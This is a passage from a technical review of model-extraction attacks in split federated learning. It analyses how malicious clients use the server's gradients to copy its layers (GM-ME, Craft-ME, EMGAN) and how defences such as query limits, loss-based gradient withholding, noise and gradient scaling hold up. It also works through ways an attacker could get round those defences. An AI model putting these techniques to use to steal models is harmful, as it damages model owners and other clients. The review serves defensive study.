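GM-ME uses real photographs, so poor pictures cannot explain its decline. Li and colleagues report that at large *N* the surrogate failed to converge, meaning that training did not bring its gradients close to the server's. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) offers a possible explanation. In a plain ReLU network before training, the correlation between the gradients at two different inputs halves with every layer between the point where the gradient is measured and the output. It is 1/4 after two layers, 1/32 after five and 1/256 after eight. The gradients of a deep network therefore look like random noise, and an adjustment that improves the match on one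 picture may do almost nothing for the next.

The correlation falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. With a common form of normalisation, the correlation is proportional to 1/√*L* for *L* layers. The proofs cover fully connected networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the problem to lessen during training. The theory therefore applies best to the surrogate at the start of an attack, when its weights are random, and less well to the trained server half.

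A result on another network fits this explanation. GM-ME reached 91.86% accuracy at *N* = 5 against MobileNetV2, which has skip connections, compared with 80.28% against VGG-11. But the gap could have a simpler cause, because the client starts with a larger share of MobileNetV2. Li and colleagues counted MobileNetV2 as 20 blocks, so when the server holds five, the client holds three-quarters of the network. With VGG-11, the client holds six of eleven layers. Only a test that hides the same share of both networks could show how much the skip connections helped.

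The result also complicates Li and colleagues' conclusion, based on Train-ME, that MobileNetV2 resists extraction better than VGG-11. A network that is less vulnerable to retraining can still be vulnerable to an attack that uses gradients, so an owner who tests only one method may misjudge the risk.

### Data, time and architecture

Craft-ME and GAN-ME can start from random noise, and Craft-ME works better with few queries. GM-ME needs real pictures, preferably similar to the target's training data. In the main experiment, they came from CIFAR-100. With digits from MNIST or SVHN instead, GM-ME did slightly worse at small *N*. The related pictures gave GM-ME an advantage only when the server half was shallow. At *N* = 5, it was less accurate than Craft-ME and GAN-ME, which used no real pictures.

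GM-ME is also the slowest, because it computes second derivatives. It took 5,554 seconds (about an hour and a half), compared with 384 for GAN-ME. Neither running time is a serious obstacle for a thief, but the difference would matter with a much larger model.

The server's architecture is a more important requirement. Li and colleagues repeated the attacks with surrogates that were longer, shorter, wider or narrower than the real server half. The other attacks worked about as well as before, but GM-ME's accuracy fell from 65.77% to between 11% and 18%. (The starting figure is lower than the 80.28% in the main results, so the settings were probably different.)

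The wider surrogate failed even though it could have matched the server's gradients perfectly. It has twice as many channels as the original, so it can compute everything the original can by setting the weights of the extra channels to zero, but training did not find this solution. Milli and colleagues' copies could still benefit from gradients when the architectures differed, perhaps because they also learned from predictions, which may have kept training from going wrong.

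GM-ME is limited in practice because the protocol does not reveal the server's architecture, so the attacker has to guess it. If the guess is wrong by a single layer, GM-ME loses almost all of its effectiveness, while Craft-ME and GAN-ME lose very little. Keeping the architecture secret therefore works best against GM-ME, the attack that produces the most faithful copies at *N* = 2.

### How much the gradients add

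An attacker with no training data depends almost entirely on the gradients, because it has no other way of knowing which activations belong to which class. Its surrogate could only guess without them, but reached almost 85% accuracy when it used them at *N* = 5, the cut that *EMGAN* later treated as realistic for this network. In that study, Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the success of Craft-ME and GAN-ME to the consistent gradients of a fixed target.

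In the 2024 experiments at the same depth, Train-ME reached a similar accuracy with 200 labelled images, so 100,000 gradient queries helped an attacker about as much as 200 labelled images. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different targets and measured accuracy at different points in training. Still, it suggests that a client with even a small collection of suitable images has little reason to use Craft-ME or GAN-ME against a server half of this size. These two attacks are useful mainly to free-riders and to clients whose data come from a different task.

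For an attacker with 1,000 training images, the gradients added almost nothing. SoftTrain-ME was slightly less accurate than Train-ME at *N* = 2 and *N* = 5, and about one point more accurate at *N* = 8. Li and colleagues also tried adding the gradient-matching loss to Train-ME's cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy term usually dominated, and the gradient-matching term made the copy worse.

The one-point gain at *N* = 8 may not come from the gradients either. Soft labels can improve a network by making it less overconfident, even if they contain no information about the target. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this by distilling a larger network into a small one on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 86.86% accuracy, and training on the larger network's probabilities gave 88.48%. When they shuffled the probabilities of the wrong classes, which removed the information about which classes are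 similar, accuracy was still 87.73%, more than half of the original improvement.

Their own method also had only a small advantage over label smoothing, which requires no gradients from the server. With a 14-layer network, it reached 91.21%, compared with 90.52% for label smoothing and 90.26% for ordinary training. Li and colleagues did not report a comparison between SoftTrain-ME and Train-ME plus label smoothing, which would be needed to tell whether SoftTrain-ME learns anything from the server.

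These results measure four attacks, none of which makes full use of the gradients from a fixed server. An attacker with 100,000 queries could send each of 10,000 CIFAR-100 pictures with all ten labels, solve for the server's probabilities and use them in Knockoff. This requires neither second derivatives nor knowledge of the exact architecture. Knockoff worked well even at large *N* when Li and colleagues left predictions switched on. If 10,000 pictures are enough, the sharp fall between *N* = 5 and *N* = 8 reflects a weakness of the attacks tested so far, and an owner can't rely on it for protection.

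## Experiments on a server model that is still being trained

When clients train a network from scratch, the server half starts with random weights and changes after every batch. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that the gradient attacks in the previous section did much worse under these conditions. A year later, *EMGAN* recovered most of the lost accuracy, mainly by training the surrogate throughout the run instead of at the end.

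### Why the same query returns different gradients

The gradient at the cut layer is *J*ᵀ(*p* − *y*), and training changes both *J* and *p*. At the start of training, a classifier with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 10%, so *p* − *y* is about −0.9 for the chosen label and 0.1 for the others. Once the server has learned to recognise the activation, *p* − *y* is almost zero for the correct label. Li, Chen and colleagues sent the same query repeatedly throughout a 200-epoch run and found that the mean and standard deviation of the returned gradient changed drastically.

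The client half also changes during training. The stolen model will use the final client half, so activations from early rounds poorly represent the inputs the surrogate will receive.

An attack that collects gradients first and trains later therefore mixes gradients from many versions of the server half. Craft-ME, for example, adjusts noise pictures until the server classifies them confidently. Suppose the server gives a picture's label a probability of 0.9 when the attacker saves the picture, but only 0.1 by the end of training. The loss on that picture has risen from 0.1 to 2.3, and the attacker trains the surrogate on a label the finished model does not predict. The problem is worse for GM-ME, which trains the surrogate to return the server's gradients, because there may be no single set of weights that fits gradients from several versions of the server half.

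An attacker can reduce the problem by starting later in training. In the 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues divided the learning rate by five at epochs 60, 120 and 160, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0004. Attacks that started at epoch 160 worked better than those that started at epoch 120. The gradients also became more consistent when more of the clients were malicious.

### Attacks late in training

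In the main 2023 experiment, ten honest clients with 5,000 images each trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. For Craft-ME, GAN-ME and GM-ME, the attacker joined as an extra client with no data and started at epoch 160. It made as many queries per epoch as an honest client, so it could send about 200,000 in the last 40 epochs, twice as many as in the fixed-server tests. For SoftTrain-ME and Train-ME, the attacker had 5,000 training images, compared with 1,000 in those tests.

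| Attack | Changing server, *N* = 2 | Changing server, *N* = 5 | Changing server, *N* = 8 | Fixed server, *N* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 85.99% | 35.58% | 15.34% | 83.46% |
| GAN-ME | 85.99% | 40.03% | 17.49% | 84.93% |
| GM-ME | 53.06% | 12.13% | 10.88% | 80.28% |
| SoftTrain-ME | 90.31% | 87.02% | 56.78% | 90.48% |
| Train-ME (no gradients) | 90.58% | 89.86% | 78.64% | 90.82% |

Li and colleagues' text says that the attacks without training data can still reach about 86% when the server holds five layers, but their table gives that figure for two layers. At five layers, the best of these attacks reached 40.03%. *EMGAN* later described the drop from an unfrozen server as more than 40 percentage points, which agrees with the table.

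GM-ME failed almost completely. It produced a meaningful copy only when the attacker used only the gradients from the last ten training steps, which left very little data. Even then, the copy's accuracy at *N* = 2 was 53.06%, compared with 92.02% against a fixed server.

For an attacker with training images, using the gradients made the results worse. SoftTrain-ME and Train-ME were about a point apart at *N* = 8 when the server was fixed, but SoftTrain-ME was 22 points worse against the changing server. It also did worse than training an entire network from scratch on the same 5,000 images, which gave 72.63%.

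The attacks also damaged the model they were meant to copy. The server cannot distinguish malicious queries from honest training examples, so it updates its weights on both. Craft-ME, GAN-ME and GM-ME send artificial or unrelated pictures, and SoftTrain-ME sends real pictures with wrong labels. Li and colleagues found that training on these examples reduced the target model's accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

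The same problem would affect an attacker who sends one activation with every label and solves for the server's probabilities. The calculation still works within a single batch, but the ten labels together train the server to give each class a probability of 10% on that activation. The recovered probabilities also describe the server only at that moment. Neither study tested this method, so nobody knows how much it would damage the target before the attacker had collected enough data.

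Li and colleagues concluded that GAN-ME copes better with a changing server than Craft-ME, because its generator can keep adjusting while Craft-ME's finished pictures go out of date. Their CIFAR-100 results support this. At *N* = 2, Craft-ME fell from 66.44% against a fixed server to 11.53% against a changing one, while GAN-ME fell only from 56.54% to 49.40%. But the opposite happened with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 at *N* = 5, where Craft-ME fell only from 61.08% to 58.76%, while GAN-ME fell from 57.61% to 32.49%. The effect of a changing server half therefore depends on the network, so it is not a reliable defence against even the simpler attacks.

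### How EMGAN works

The 2023 attacks trained the surrogate only after the clients had finished training the target. In EMGAN (Early-Mix-GAN), the attacker trains the surrogate from the first epoch to the last. Li, Chen and colleagues tested it with VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, using five clients, one of them the attacker. The clients held six layers and the server held five. In each step, the attacker does the following:

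1. It takes the next generator from a pool of ten and uses it to make pictures for a set of chosen labels.
2. It mixes these pictures with its own real ones or, if it has none, with each other.
3. It runs the batch through the current client half and trains the surrogate on the resulting activations and labels, using cross-entropy loss.
4. It sends the same activations and labels to the server, which returns the gradients.
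5. It continues the backpropagation through the client half and into the generator, and adjusts the generator to lower the server's loss.

As in GAN-ME, the gradients only affect which images the surrogate trains on. The attack also uses many more queries than the earlier ones. The attacker has no data of its own and trains alongside four honest clients that hold 12,500 images each. If it sends as many examples as each honest client does, it makes about 2.5 million queries in 200 epochs.

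The pool of generators is meant to counter mode collapse, which also affected GAN-ME. Li, Chen and colleagues found that the pictures for one class were nearly identical within an epoch but changed between epochs as the server changed. The ten generators have the same design but start from different random weights and take turns. Together they produced more varied pictures for each class than a single generator did.

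The mixing step adapts Mixup, a common way to enlarge a small dataset by blending pairs of pictures. Applied to a synthetic picture and a real one, Mixup gives

*X*ₘᵢₓ = (1 − α)*X*ₛᵧₙ + α*X*ᵣₑₐₗ,

where α sets the share of the real picture. This made the surrogate less accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues found that the server had low confidence in the blended pictures, probably because they resembled neither kind of picture it had trained on. A surrogate that learns firm labels for such pictures can put the boundaries between classes in the wrong places.

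Their replacement, ProperMix, uses

*X*ₘᵢₓ = clip(*X*ₛᵧₙ + α*X*ᵣₑₐₗ, −1, 1).

ProperMix does not scale down the synthetic picture, and its clip function limits every pixel to the range from −1 to 1. For example, for a synthetic pixel of 0.9, a real pixel of 0.4 and an α of 0.5, Mixup gives 0.65, while ProperMix gives 1.1, which the clip function reduces to 1. The attacker draws α at random in each step, from 0.4 to 0.6 if it has real pictures and from 0.6 to 0.8 if it mixes synthetic ones.

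In the more important change, the attacker sends the mixture to the server and uses the returned gradient to train the generator. When the mixture includes real data, it keeps the label of its synthetic part, even if the real picture belongs to another class. The generator therefore has to learn patterns that the server can still classify with another picture laid over them. The server classified these mixtures with higher confidence than those made with Mixup.

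### What each component adds

Li, Chen and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the copy's accuracy at the end of training. They did this for an attacker with no data and for one with 50 training images (0.1% of the training set).

| Attack | No data | 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | 45.45% (GAN-ME) | 71.71% (Train-ME) |
| Surrogate trained from the first epoch | 74.06% | 76.45% |
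| One generator added | already included | 79.47% |
| Ten generators | 75.45% | 80.53% |
| ProperMix (complete EMGAN) | 81.25% | 83.65% |

The target reached about 90% in both cases. Li, Chen and colleagues report an 11-point gap between the target and the copy made by the attacker with no data, but their tables list 89.18% for the target and 81.25% for the copy, a gap of about 8 points.

For the attacker with no data, most of the improvement came from starting early, which added 28.6 points. ProperMix added 5.8, and the ten generators added 1.4. The complete attack came within four points of the 84.93% that GAN-ME reached against a fixed server, although GAN-ME used far fewer queries.

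The result is less impressive when compared with retraining, because Train-ME reached almost the same accuracy with 100 labelled images. By that measure, the gradients EMGAN uses help an attacker who has no images about as much as 100 labelled images would.

### Separating the gradients from the early start

The attacker can also start Train-ME in the first epoch, training its surrogate on its real pictures with each new version of the client half. It takes part in training like any other client but does not use the server's gradients to make pictures. Li, Chen and colleagues compared this early version with ordinary Train-ME and the complete EMGAN attack for three amounts of data.

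| Training images | Train-ME | Train-ME with an early start | EMGAN | EMGAN's lead over the early start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 71.71% | 76.34% | 83.65% | 7.3 points |
| 100 (0.2%) | 80.78% | 82.00% | 84.35% | 2.4 points |
| 200 (0.4%) | 83.35% | 84.56% | 85.85% | 1.3 points |

(The early-start figure for 50 images differs slightly from the 76.45% in the previous table because the paper gives both.)

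With 50 images, EMGAN was 12 points more accurate than Train-ME, and nearly 5 of those points came from starting early. The gradient queries could have added at most the remaining 7. With 200 images, they could have added just over 1 point at most. The attacker therefore gains almost nothing from gradients once it has 20 labelled images per class, even though the server still holds five layers.

The gradients' contribution could be even smaller, because generators and mixing add variety to a small training set, which could help even without the server's gradients. Li, Chen and colleagues did not report the control needed to test this, which is running EMGAN with untrained generators. The 2022 follow-up to *MEGEX* included a similar control.

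An attacker with no data needs gradients to make pictures, and starting early gives it more useful pictures. Because the early start and the gradients work together, it makes little sense to credit each with a separate number of points.

### Why an early start might help

Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that pictures from the early epochs act as an easy curriculum. The server half is still simple then, so the pictures that fit it are probably easier for the surrogate to learn from, and they become harder as training continues. When the researchers delayed the surrogate's training by 50, 100 or 150 epochs, its accuracy rose quickly at first but levelled off lower than with an early start. An early-starting surrogate also did better with the changing server's gradients than with consistent ones, but learned more slowly. By this account, the changes in the server that ruined the 2023 attacks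 can help an attacker who follows them as they happen. The delay test is not conclusive, because a surrogate that starts late also trains for fewer epochs.

Gao and Zhang (2023), working independently, had already found a similar effect in the opposite direction, with a curious server copying the client's half. In *PCAT*, the server has a few labelled examples and trains a substitute for the client's layers by connecting it to the real server half. In one experiment on MNIST with only ten examples, the complete model reached 51.33% accuracy when the server trained both halves itself, 83.05% when it trained the substitute after the real training had ended, and 90.7% when it trained the substitute alongside the real model.

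The advantage also appeared on harder tasks. With 250 images per class from CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 whose first two layers belonged to the client, accuracy rose from 85.62% to 89.48%. With ten images per class from Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 69.8% to 73.46%. As in the EMGAN experiments, the attack that followed the training converged more slowly but produced a better copy.

This attacker knows far more than a malicious client does. It has the exact weights of the server half at every step and can run its own examples through them without changing the target. The results suggest that an attacker can learn more from a changing model than from a finished one, but they do not show that gradients alone are enough to steal the server half.

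Gao and Zhang also found that starting slightly late can be better than starting at once. On MNIST, with one example per class, accuracy rose from 89.57% to 91.05% when the attacker skipped the first 100 batches. During those batches, the model's weights are still close to random and may steer the substitute in the wrong direction. The shortest delay that Li, Chen and colleagues tested was 50 epochs, so EMGAN might also benefit from a much shorter one.

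Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, explain why the timing can matter. They trained a small network to imitate a larger one on a puzzle called sparse parity. The input is a list of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer depends on whether the product of six of them is positive. The hard part is finding which six matter. The large network's accuracy stayed flat for millions of steps and then rose sharply. During that rise, its predictions were noticeably correlated with each of the six numbers, but the correlation faded with further training.

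The small network solved the puzzle if it learned first from a version of the large network saved in the middle of the rise, and then from the finished version. Versions saved at the beginning or end of the rise did not help in the same way. Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that, with a simplified training procedure, an intermediate version can reduce the number of examples the small network needs. Their small network learned from the large one's predictions, which a split-learning client does not receive. A client that recovered the server's probabilities by sending every label could try the same approach, but this would damage the target as described above.

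None of this fully explains why an early start helped Train-ME, which learns only from real pictures and their labels. The reason may be that the client half keeps changing. Each time the clients receive new weights, the attacker's 50 pictures produce slightly different activations, so the surrogate trains on more varied inputs than it would with a finished client half. That would also explain why an early start helped less when the attacker had more pictures.

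### When clients have different classes

Clients often have different kinds of data. To simulate this, Li, Chen and colleagues gave each client images from only some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They found that the attacker with no data usually did better than the one with 50 images.

| Classes per client | Target, attacker with 50 images | Copy | Target, attacker with no data | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
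| 2 | 70.66% | 19.49% | 63.25% | 65.47% |
| 4 | 84.77% | 36.17% | 77.11% | 68.89% |
| 6 | 86.22% | 51.92% | 80.54% | 73.03% |
| 8 | 87.63% | 69.64% | 85.31% | 78.14% |
| 10 | 90.06% | 83.65% | 89.18% | 81.25% |

The difference comes from how the published algorithm chooses labels for the synthetic pictures. An attacker with real data takes the labels from that data, so the generators never make pictures of the missing classes. The copies that learned only two or four classes came close to their upper limits of 20% and 40% accuracy. An attacker with no data chooses at random from all ten labels, so its copy learns every class.

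An attacker with images of only a few classes could easily combine the two methods, using real images for those classes and generated ones for the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues did not test this, so their figures for the attacker with 50 images probably understate the risk. Gradients also help an attacker most when its data is uneven, because retraining cannot teach the surrogate about classes missing from that data.

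The copy made without data was slightly more accurate than the target when each client had two classes. This may be because the attacker trained the copy on equal numbers of pictures from all ten classes, while the target learned from clients with very uneven data.

The targets were less accurate when the attacker had no data. The gap was more than 7 points with two or four classes per client, but less than 1 point with all ten. Synthetic pictures may lower the target's accuracy more when the honest clients' data is uneven. But the two columns come from separate runs, and the paper does not give the target's accuracy without an attacker, so part of the difference could come from how the classes were distributed.

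### More clients and longer training

Li, Chen and colleagues report that EMGAN improves dramatically as the number of clients grows. With five clients, the copy reached 83.65% if the attacker had 50 images and 81.25% if it had none. With 50 clients, it reached 87.99% and 87.66%. But the researchers also trained for longer with 20 or 50 clients, extending the run from 200 epochs to 800 or 2,000 because only some of the clients took part in each epoch.

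When ten clients all took part in every epoch of a 200-epoch run, the attack did worse than with five clients. The copy reached 78.28% with 50 images and 76.92% with none. When half of the ten clients took part at a time and training lasted 400 epochs, the copy reached 87.93% with 50 images and 79.37% with none. The number of clients cannot explain the improvement because it was the same in both settings.

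The attacker would have taken part in about 200 epochs in both runs. Li, Chen and colleagues think spreading these epochs over a longer run helps because the server changes more between the attacker's turns, which gives the surrogate more varied pictures. The longer run also gave the attacker a more accurate target and probably a better client half, which could help for the same reason that Train-ME works. Li, Chen and colleagues describe the difference between the two runs as 3 points, which is roughly right for the attacker with no data, but it was nearly 10 points for the attacker with 50 images.

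### Server depth and the limits of the evidence

Li, Chen and colleagues also moved the cut so that the server held six, seven or eight layers instead of five. The copies became less accurate and less faithful, both with and without training images. They show these results only in a graph and conclude that a shorter client half can block the attack effectively. They list deep server halves and large numbers of classes as the main weaknesses of EMGAN.

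All the accuracies the paper reports for EMGAN appear to come from VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, a small network and small images by current standards. The description of the experiments also lists CIFAR-100, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet, but the paper gives no extraction results for them. It also does not test whether adversarial examples made on an EMGAN copy fool the original. The attacker's low loss on its own images could also reveal it, and Li, Chen and colleagues propose a defence based on this.

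*EMGAN* appeared in March 2024, and all six of its authors had also worked on the 2023 study. They published their code, but no other team appears to have repeated the experiments or published a stronger attack by a client on a changing server half. Other work uses similar methods for different purposes. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) had already adapted an attack in which a malicious client trains a generator during split learning, but used it to reveal what other clients' data looked like. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) measures how much gradients help an attacker recover a client's text from a split language model, not how much they reveal about the server's layers.

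Some researchers have worked on ways to prove ownership after a theft. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning*, hid a signature in the weights of the server's batch normalisation layers. They tested whether it survives fine-tuning, pruning and lower numerical precision, which all modify a copy of the original weights. An EMGAN surrogate starts from random weights and never receives the server's, so there is little reason to expect it to carry the signature.

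## Tests of giving the client fewer, coarser or noisier gradients

A server can limit the number of queries, withhold some replies, or shorten, round or add noise to the gradients it returns. Researchers have tested only query limits and withheld replies against a client that is copying the server's half of the model. The evidence on noise and rounding comes from related attacks and from the mathematics of the gradients.

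### Limits on the number of queries

Li and colleagues repeated their attacks on a fixed VGG-11 with 10,000 gradient queries instead of 100,000. The server held five layers. The table gives each copy's accuracy, then its fidelity.

| Attack | 100,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 83.46% / 86.32% | 76.67% / 78.38% |
| GAN-ME | 84.93% / 87.49% | 80.57% / 82.66% |
| GM-ME | 80.28% / 84.33% | 65.77% / 69.60% |
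| SoftTrain-ME | 90.48% / 94.67% | 90.57% / 94.76% |

Cutting the query budget by 90% lowered Craft-ME's accuracy by about 7 points, GAN-ME's by about 4 and GM-ME's by nearly 15, the largest drop. SoftTrain-ME lost no accuracy, because it needs only 10,000 queries. The earlier tests of longer, shorter, wider and narrower surrogates also used 10,000 queries, which explains why GM-ME started from 65.77% there.

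GM-ME may have had too few queries even with the larger budget. Li and colleagues state in their appendix that GM-ME queries all 50,000 pictures in the related dataset. A budget of 100,000 queries therefore allows an average of two labels per picture, too few to determine the server's ten probabilities.

Craft-ME loses accuracy because it has fewer pictures to train on. At 20 queries per picture, 10,000 queries produce only 500 pictures. Li and colleagues found that 20 steps per picture worked better than 50, probably because the attacker could make more pictures with the same number of queries.

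They also tried 1,000 queries, enough for only 50 crafted pictures. With the reduced budgets, most attacks still succeeded when the server held fewer than four layers. GAN-ME was the exception because its generator needs many updates before it produces useful pictures.

A query limit low enough to hinder these attacks would also hinder honest clients. A client with 5,000 images uses 10,000 queries in two epochs, and the clients in the 2023 experiments trained for 200 epochs. A limit might be practical for a short fine-tuning run, but even then an attacker could register as several clients. Oksuz and colleagues raise the same objection to query limits on explanation services.

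### Withholding gradients when the loss is low

In *EMGAN*, Li, Chen and colleagues proposed a more selective defence called loss-based gradient dispatching. The server returns gradients only when a client's loss is above the average training loss multiplied by a constant β. EMGAN's generated pictures have a low loss by design, so the attacker's loss usually falls below this threshold.

The rule should do little harm to honest clients, because a low loss usually means a small gradient. If the server already gives the right label a probability of 0.99, training on that example would change the client's half of the model very little. Li, Chen and colleagues report that the defence blocked most of the attacker's queries without affecting honest clients. They do not give the value of β or the target's accuracy with the defence in place.

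The copy made without training data fell from 81% accuracy to 38%. The copy made with data fell by 8 points, to 75%. (The paper says that this attacker had 1% of the training data, but the size of the drop fits the main experiment, in which it had 0.1%, or 50 images.)

An attacker with 50 images reached about 76% by training its surrogate from the first epoch without using gradients to make images. The defence therefore seems to remove almost all of the attacker's gain from the gradients, but none of its gain from the client half and its own images.

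Li, Chen and colleagues found that the defence stops working when honest clients also have little data, as they would in a network of phones. A model can fit a small dataset closely, so honest clients have a low loss too, and the server cannot tell them from the attacker.

They did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could raise its loss by sending wrong labels. If it sends one activation with all *K* labels, the average loss is

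−(1/*K*) Σₖ ln *p*ₖ ≥ ln *K*,

whatever the server predicts. With ten classes, the average is at least 2.3, which is about the loss of an untrained classifier. A server that compares the average loss of each batch with the threshold would therefore return the gradients an attacker needs to solve for the predictions.

If the server instead checks each example separately, it may withhold only the gradient for the label it considers most likely. The attacker then lacks one of the gradients it needs to calculate all the probabilities, but it can tell from the missing reply which class the server predicts, and CopyCat needs only that class. To avoid this leak, the server would also have to withhold some gradients for unlikely labels, but an honest client needs those gradients when the model is wrong.

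A server could also check its own weights for signs of an attack. The survey of split learning for language models by Liu and colleagues describes SafeSplit, which compares the server's weights before and after each client's training to detect attacks by clients. Sending every label for the same activation pushes the server towards giving them equal probabilities, so a similar check might detect this attack. No one appears to have tried such a check against model extraction.

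### Noise and smoothing

Neither of the two main studies tested noisy gradients, and no later study appears to have tested them against a client copying the server half. The closest experiment is in *ExPLoit*, where Kariyappa and Qureshi studied label theft in split learning when one party holds the inputs and the other holds the labels. The party with the inputs jointly trains a surrogate of the other party's layers and a guessed label for every input, so that the surrogate returns the same gradients as the real layers.

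As a defence, the party with the labels shortens any gradient *g* whose length is above 1 and adds random noise:

*g* / max(‖*g*‖, 1) + η,

where each entry of η comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained models for 50 epochs with different values of σ. On Fashion-MNIST, noise reduced the accuracy of the stolen labels by 51.8% and the model's own accuracy by only 2.26%. On CIFAR-10, reducing the accuracy of the stolen labels by 79% reduced the model's accuracy by 38%.

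They suggest that the noise harms the first party's layers, and that poor training of those layers reduces performance more on harder datasets. The same would apply in split federated learning, where the server can update its own half with exact gradients while the client half learns from noisy ones. The harm might be smaller in fine-tuning, since the client half already extracts useful features when training starts.

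The *ExPLoit* results do not show how much noise would stop model extraction, because the attacker in that experiment doesn't know the labels and follows the protocol. A malicious client in split federated learning can send the same activation with several labels and compare the gradients the server returns, which that attacker cannot do.

*ExPLoit* also shows that a defence can look stronger than it is when researchers test it against a weak attack. With gradient matching alone and no added noise, the attack recovered 27.83% of the Fashion-MNIST labels. It recovered 99.84% with two extra terms in its loss, one for the expected mix of labels and one that rewards confident guesses the surrogate agrees with. GM-ME uses gradient matching alone, so noise that stops it might not stop a better version of the attack.

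Experiments on explanation services have tested milder changes to gradients, such as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many randomly perturbed copies of an input. Milli and colleagues found that it made practically no difference to their extraction attack, although they had chosen its settings to produce the clearest saliency maps. SmoothGrad removes noise from an explanation, so this result is weak evidence about a server that adds noise to each reply. The attacker also received exact predictions with the gradients.

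Processing gradients had more effect on MEGEX, the attack that uses them to train a generator. Oksuz and colleagues report that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which combines gradients from a series of inputs, remained useful to the attacker on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN but were less effective on CIFAR-10. The 2022 follow-up to *MEGEX* concluded that the attack needs more accurate gradients on harder datasets. CIFAR-10 was also the only dataset on which exact gradients had clearly helped, so it is the only one where we would expect less accurate gradients to matter.

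Oksuz and colleagues also describe a test of deliberately altered explanations that used the attack from *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2023). Altering the explanations changed the attack's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. But the explanations were LIME scores and Grad-CAM maps, which highlight important regions of a picture, and the service returned its predictions unaltered. The attacker may have depended mostly on those predictions, which a split-learning client does not receive.

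### How errors affect the recovered predictions

The identity Σₖ *p*ₖ*g*ₖ = 0 gives a more direct estimate of the effect of inaccurate gradients. A client that sends one activation with every label solves this equation for the probabilities *p*. In the worked example from the section on mathematics, the gradients were (−0.3, 0.4), (0.7, −0.6) and (−0.3, −0.6), and the true probabilities were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The table shows the probabilities the client would calculate if the server altered these gradients.

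| Change to the gradients | Probabilities the client recovers |
|---|---|
| None | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| Add 0.1 to the first entry of *g*₁ | (0.60, 0.24, 0.16) |
| Round every entry to the nearest 0.25 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Send only the sign of each entry | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) |
| Double *g*₁ and leave the others alone | (0.43, 0.43, 0.14) |
| Scale every gradient to length 1 | (0.47, 0.43, 0.10) |

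Adding 0.1 to the entry of −0.3 is a large change, but the client still identifies the most likely class and recovers its probability exactly. Rounding to the nearest 0.25 also leaves class 1 as the most likely. If the server sends only signs, classes 1 and 2 tie.

This example has only two entries per gradient, so the client has just enough equations to find the answer. A real cut layer may have thousands of entries, while ten classes require only nine independent equations. The client can therefore find the probabilities that best fit all the entries, and many of the random errors cancel out.

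One error does not cancel. If each gradient has *d* entries and the server adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every entry, then for any weights *w*ₖ that add up to 1, the expected squared length of the weighted sum is

‖Σₖ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ‖² + *d*σ² Σₖ *w*ₖ².

The second term is smallest when all the weights are equal, so a client that minimises the total will underestimate how confident the server is. A client that knows σ can subtract this term. It can estimate σ by repeating a query to a fixed server and measuring how much the replies vary.

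The client can also reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the replies. If the noise is independent, averaging *n* replies divides its standard deviation by √*n*, so 100 replies reduce a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.01. If the server half is changing, the client can put the copies of the query into one batch so that they all go through the same version. Oksuz and colleagues likewise warn that an attacker can combine repeated noisy explanations.

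To average out the noise using 100 replies for each of ten labels, the client needs 1,000 queries per activation. A budget of 100,000 queries then covers 100 activations, instead of 10,000 with one reply per label. Noise could therefore make extraction much harder, especially if queries are also limited. An attacker who needs only the most likely class can stop averaging much earlier.

The server could stop the client from averaging out the noise by adding the same noise to the gradient each time the client repeats an activation and label. The client could then change the activation slightly and query again. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the matrix *J* of logit derivatives stays the same and the probabilities change very little, so the client would receive almost the same gradient with new noise.

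Oksuz and colleagues also caution against relying on differential privacy to protect a model. Differential privacy uses calibrated noise to limit how much an output can reveal about any single training example. An attacker can still copy a model trained this way, because the guarantee covers the training data, not the function the model computes.

### Changing the length of each gradient

Multiplying gradients by random numbers has a different effect from adding noise. If the server multiplies the reply for label *k* by a positive number *s*ₖ, the client's equations give weights proportional to *p*ₖ/*s*ₖ. In the table, doubling *g*₁ halves the apparent probability of class 1 relative to the others. The client cannot tell from a single set of replies how much of the result comes from *p* and how much from the scaling. Using one number for the whole batch would not protect the server, because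 the number would cancel out.

Scaling each gradient by a random positive number would preserve its direction, so an honest client would train as if the learning rate varied from one example to the next. Random scaling might therefore harm training less than added noise, but no one appears to have tested it against extraction. An attacker could average out the scaling by repeating queries unless the server always used the same scaling factor for the same activation and label.

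Scaling every gradient to length 1 needs no random numbers. With two classes, this hides the prediction completely, because only the ratio of the two gradients' lengths reveals it. With more classes, the gradients' directions still reveal something about *p*. The drawback is that examples the model already classifies well would affect the client's part of the model as strongly as those it gets wrong.

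*Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses random scaling and random directions to protect the client's labels when fine-tuning language models. In the U-shaped configuration it uses, the client sends gradients to the server, which could use them to work out the client's text. The method also calculates these gradients from only some of the words, so that no possible text fully explains what the server sees.

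The client chooses the random scaling, so it can correct the gradients that return to its first layers. A server protecting its own layers from a client cannot do the same, because the client that needs accurate gradients is also the suspected thief. Any correction the server sent would also help the client steal those layers.

### Shortened and rounded gradients

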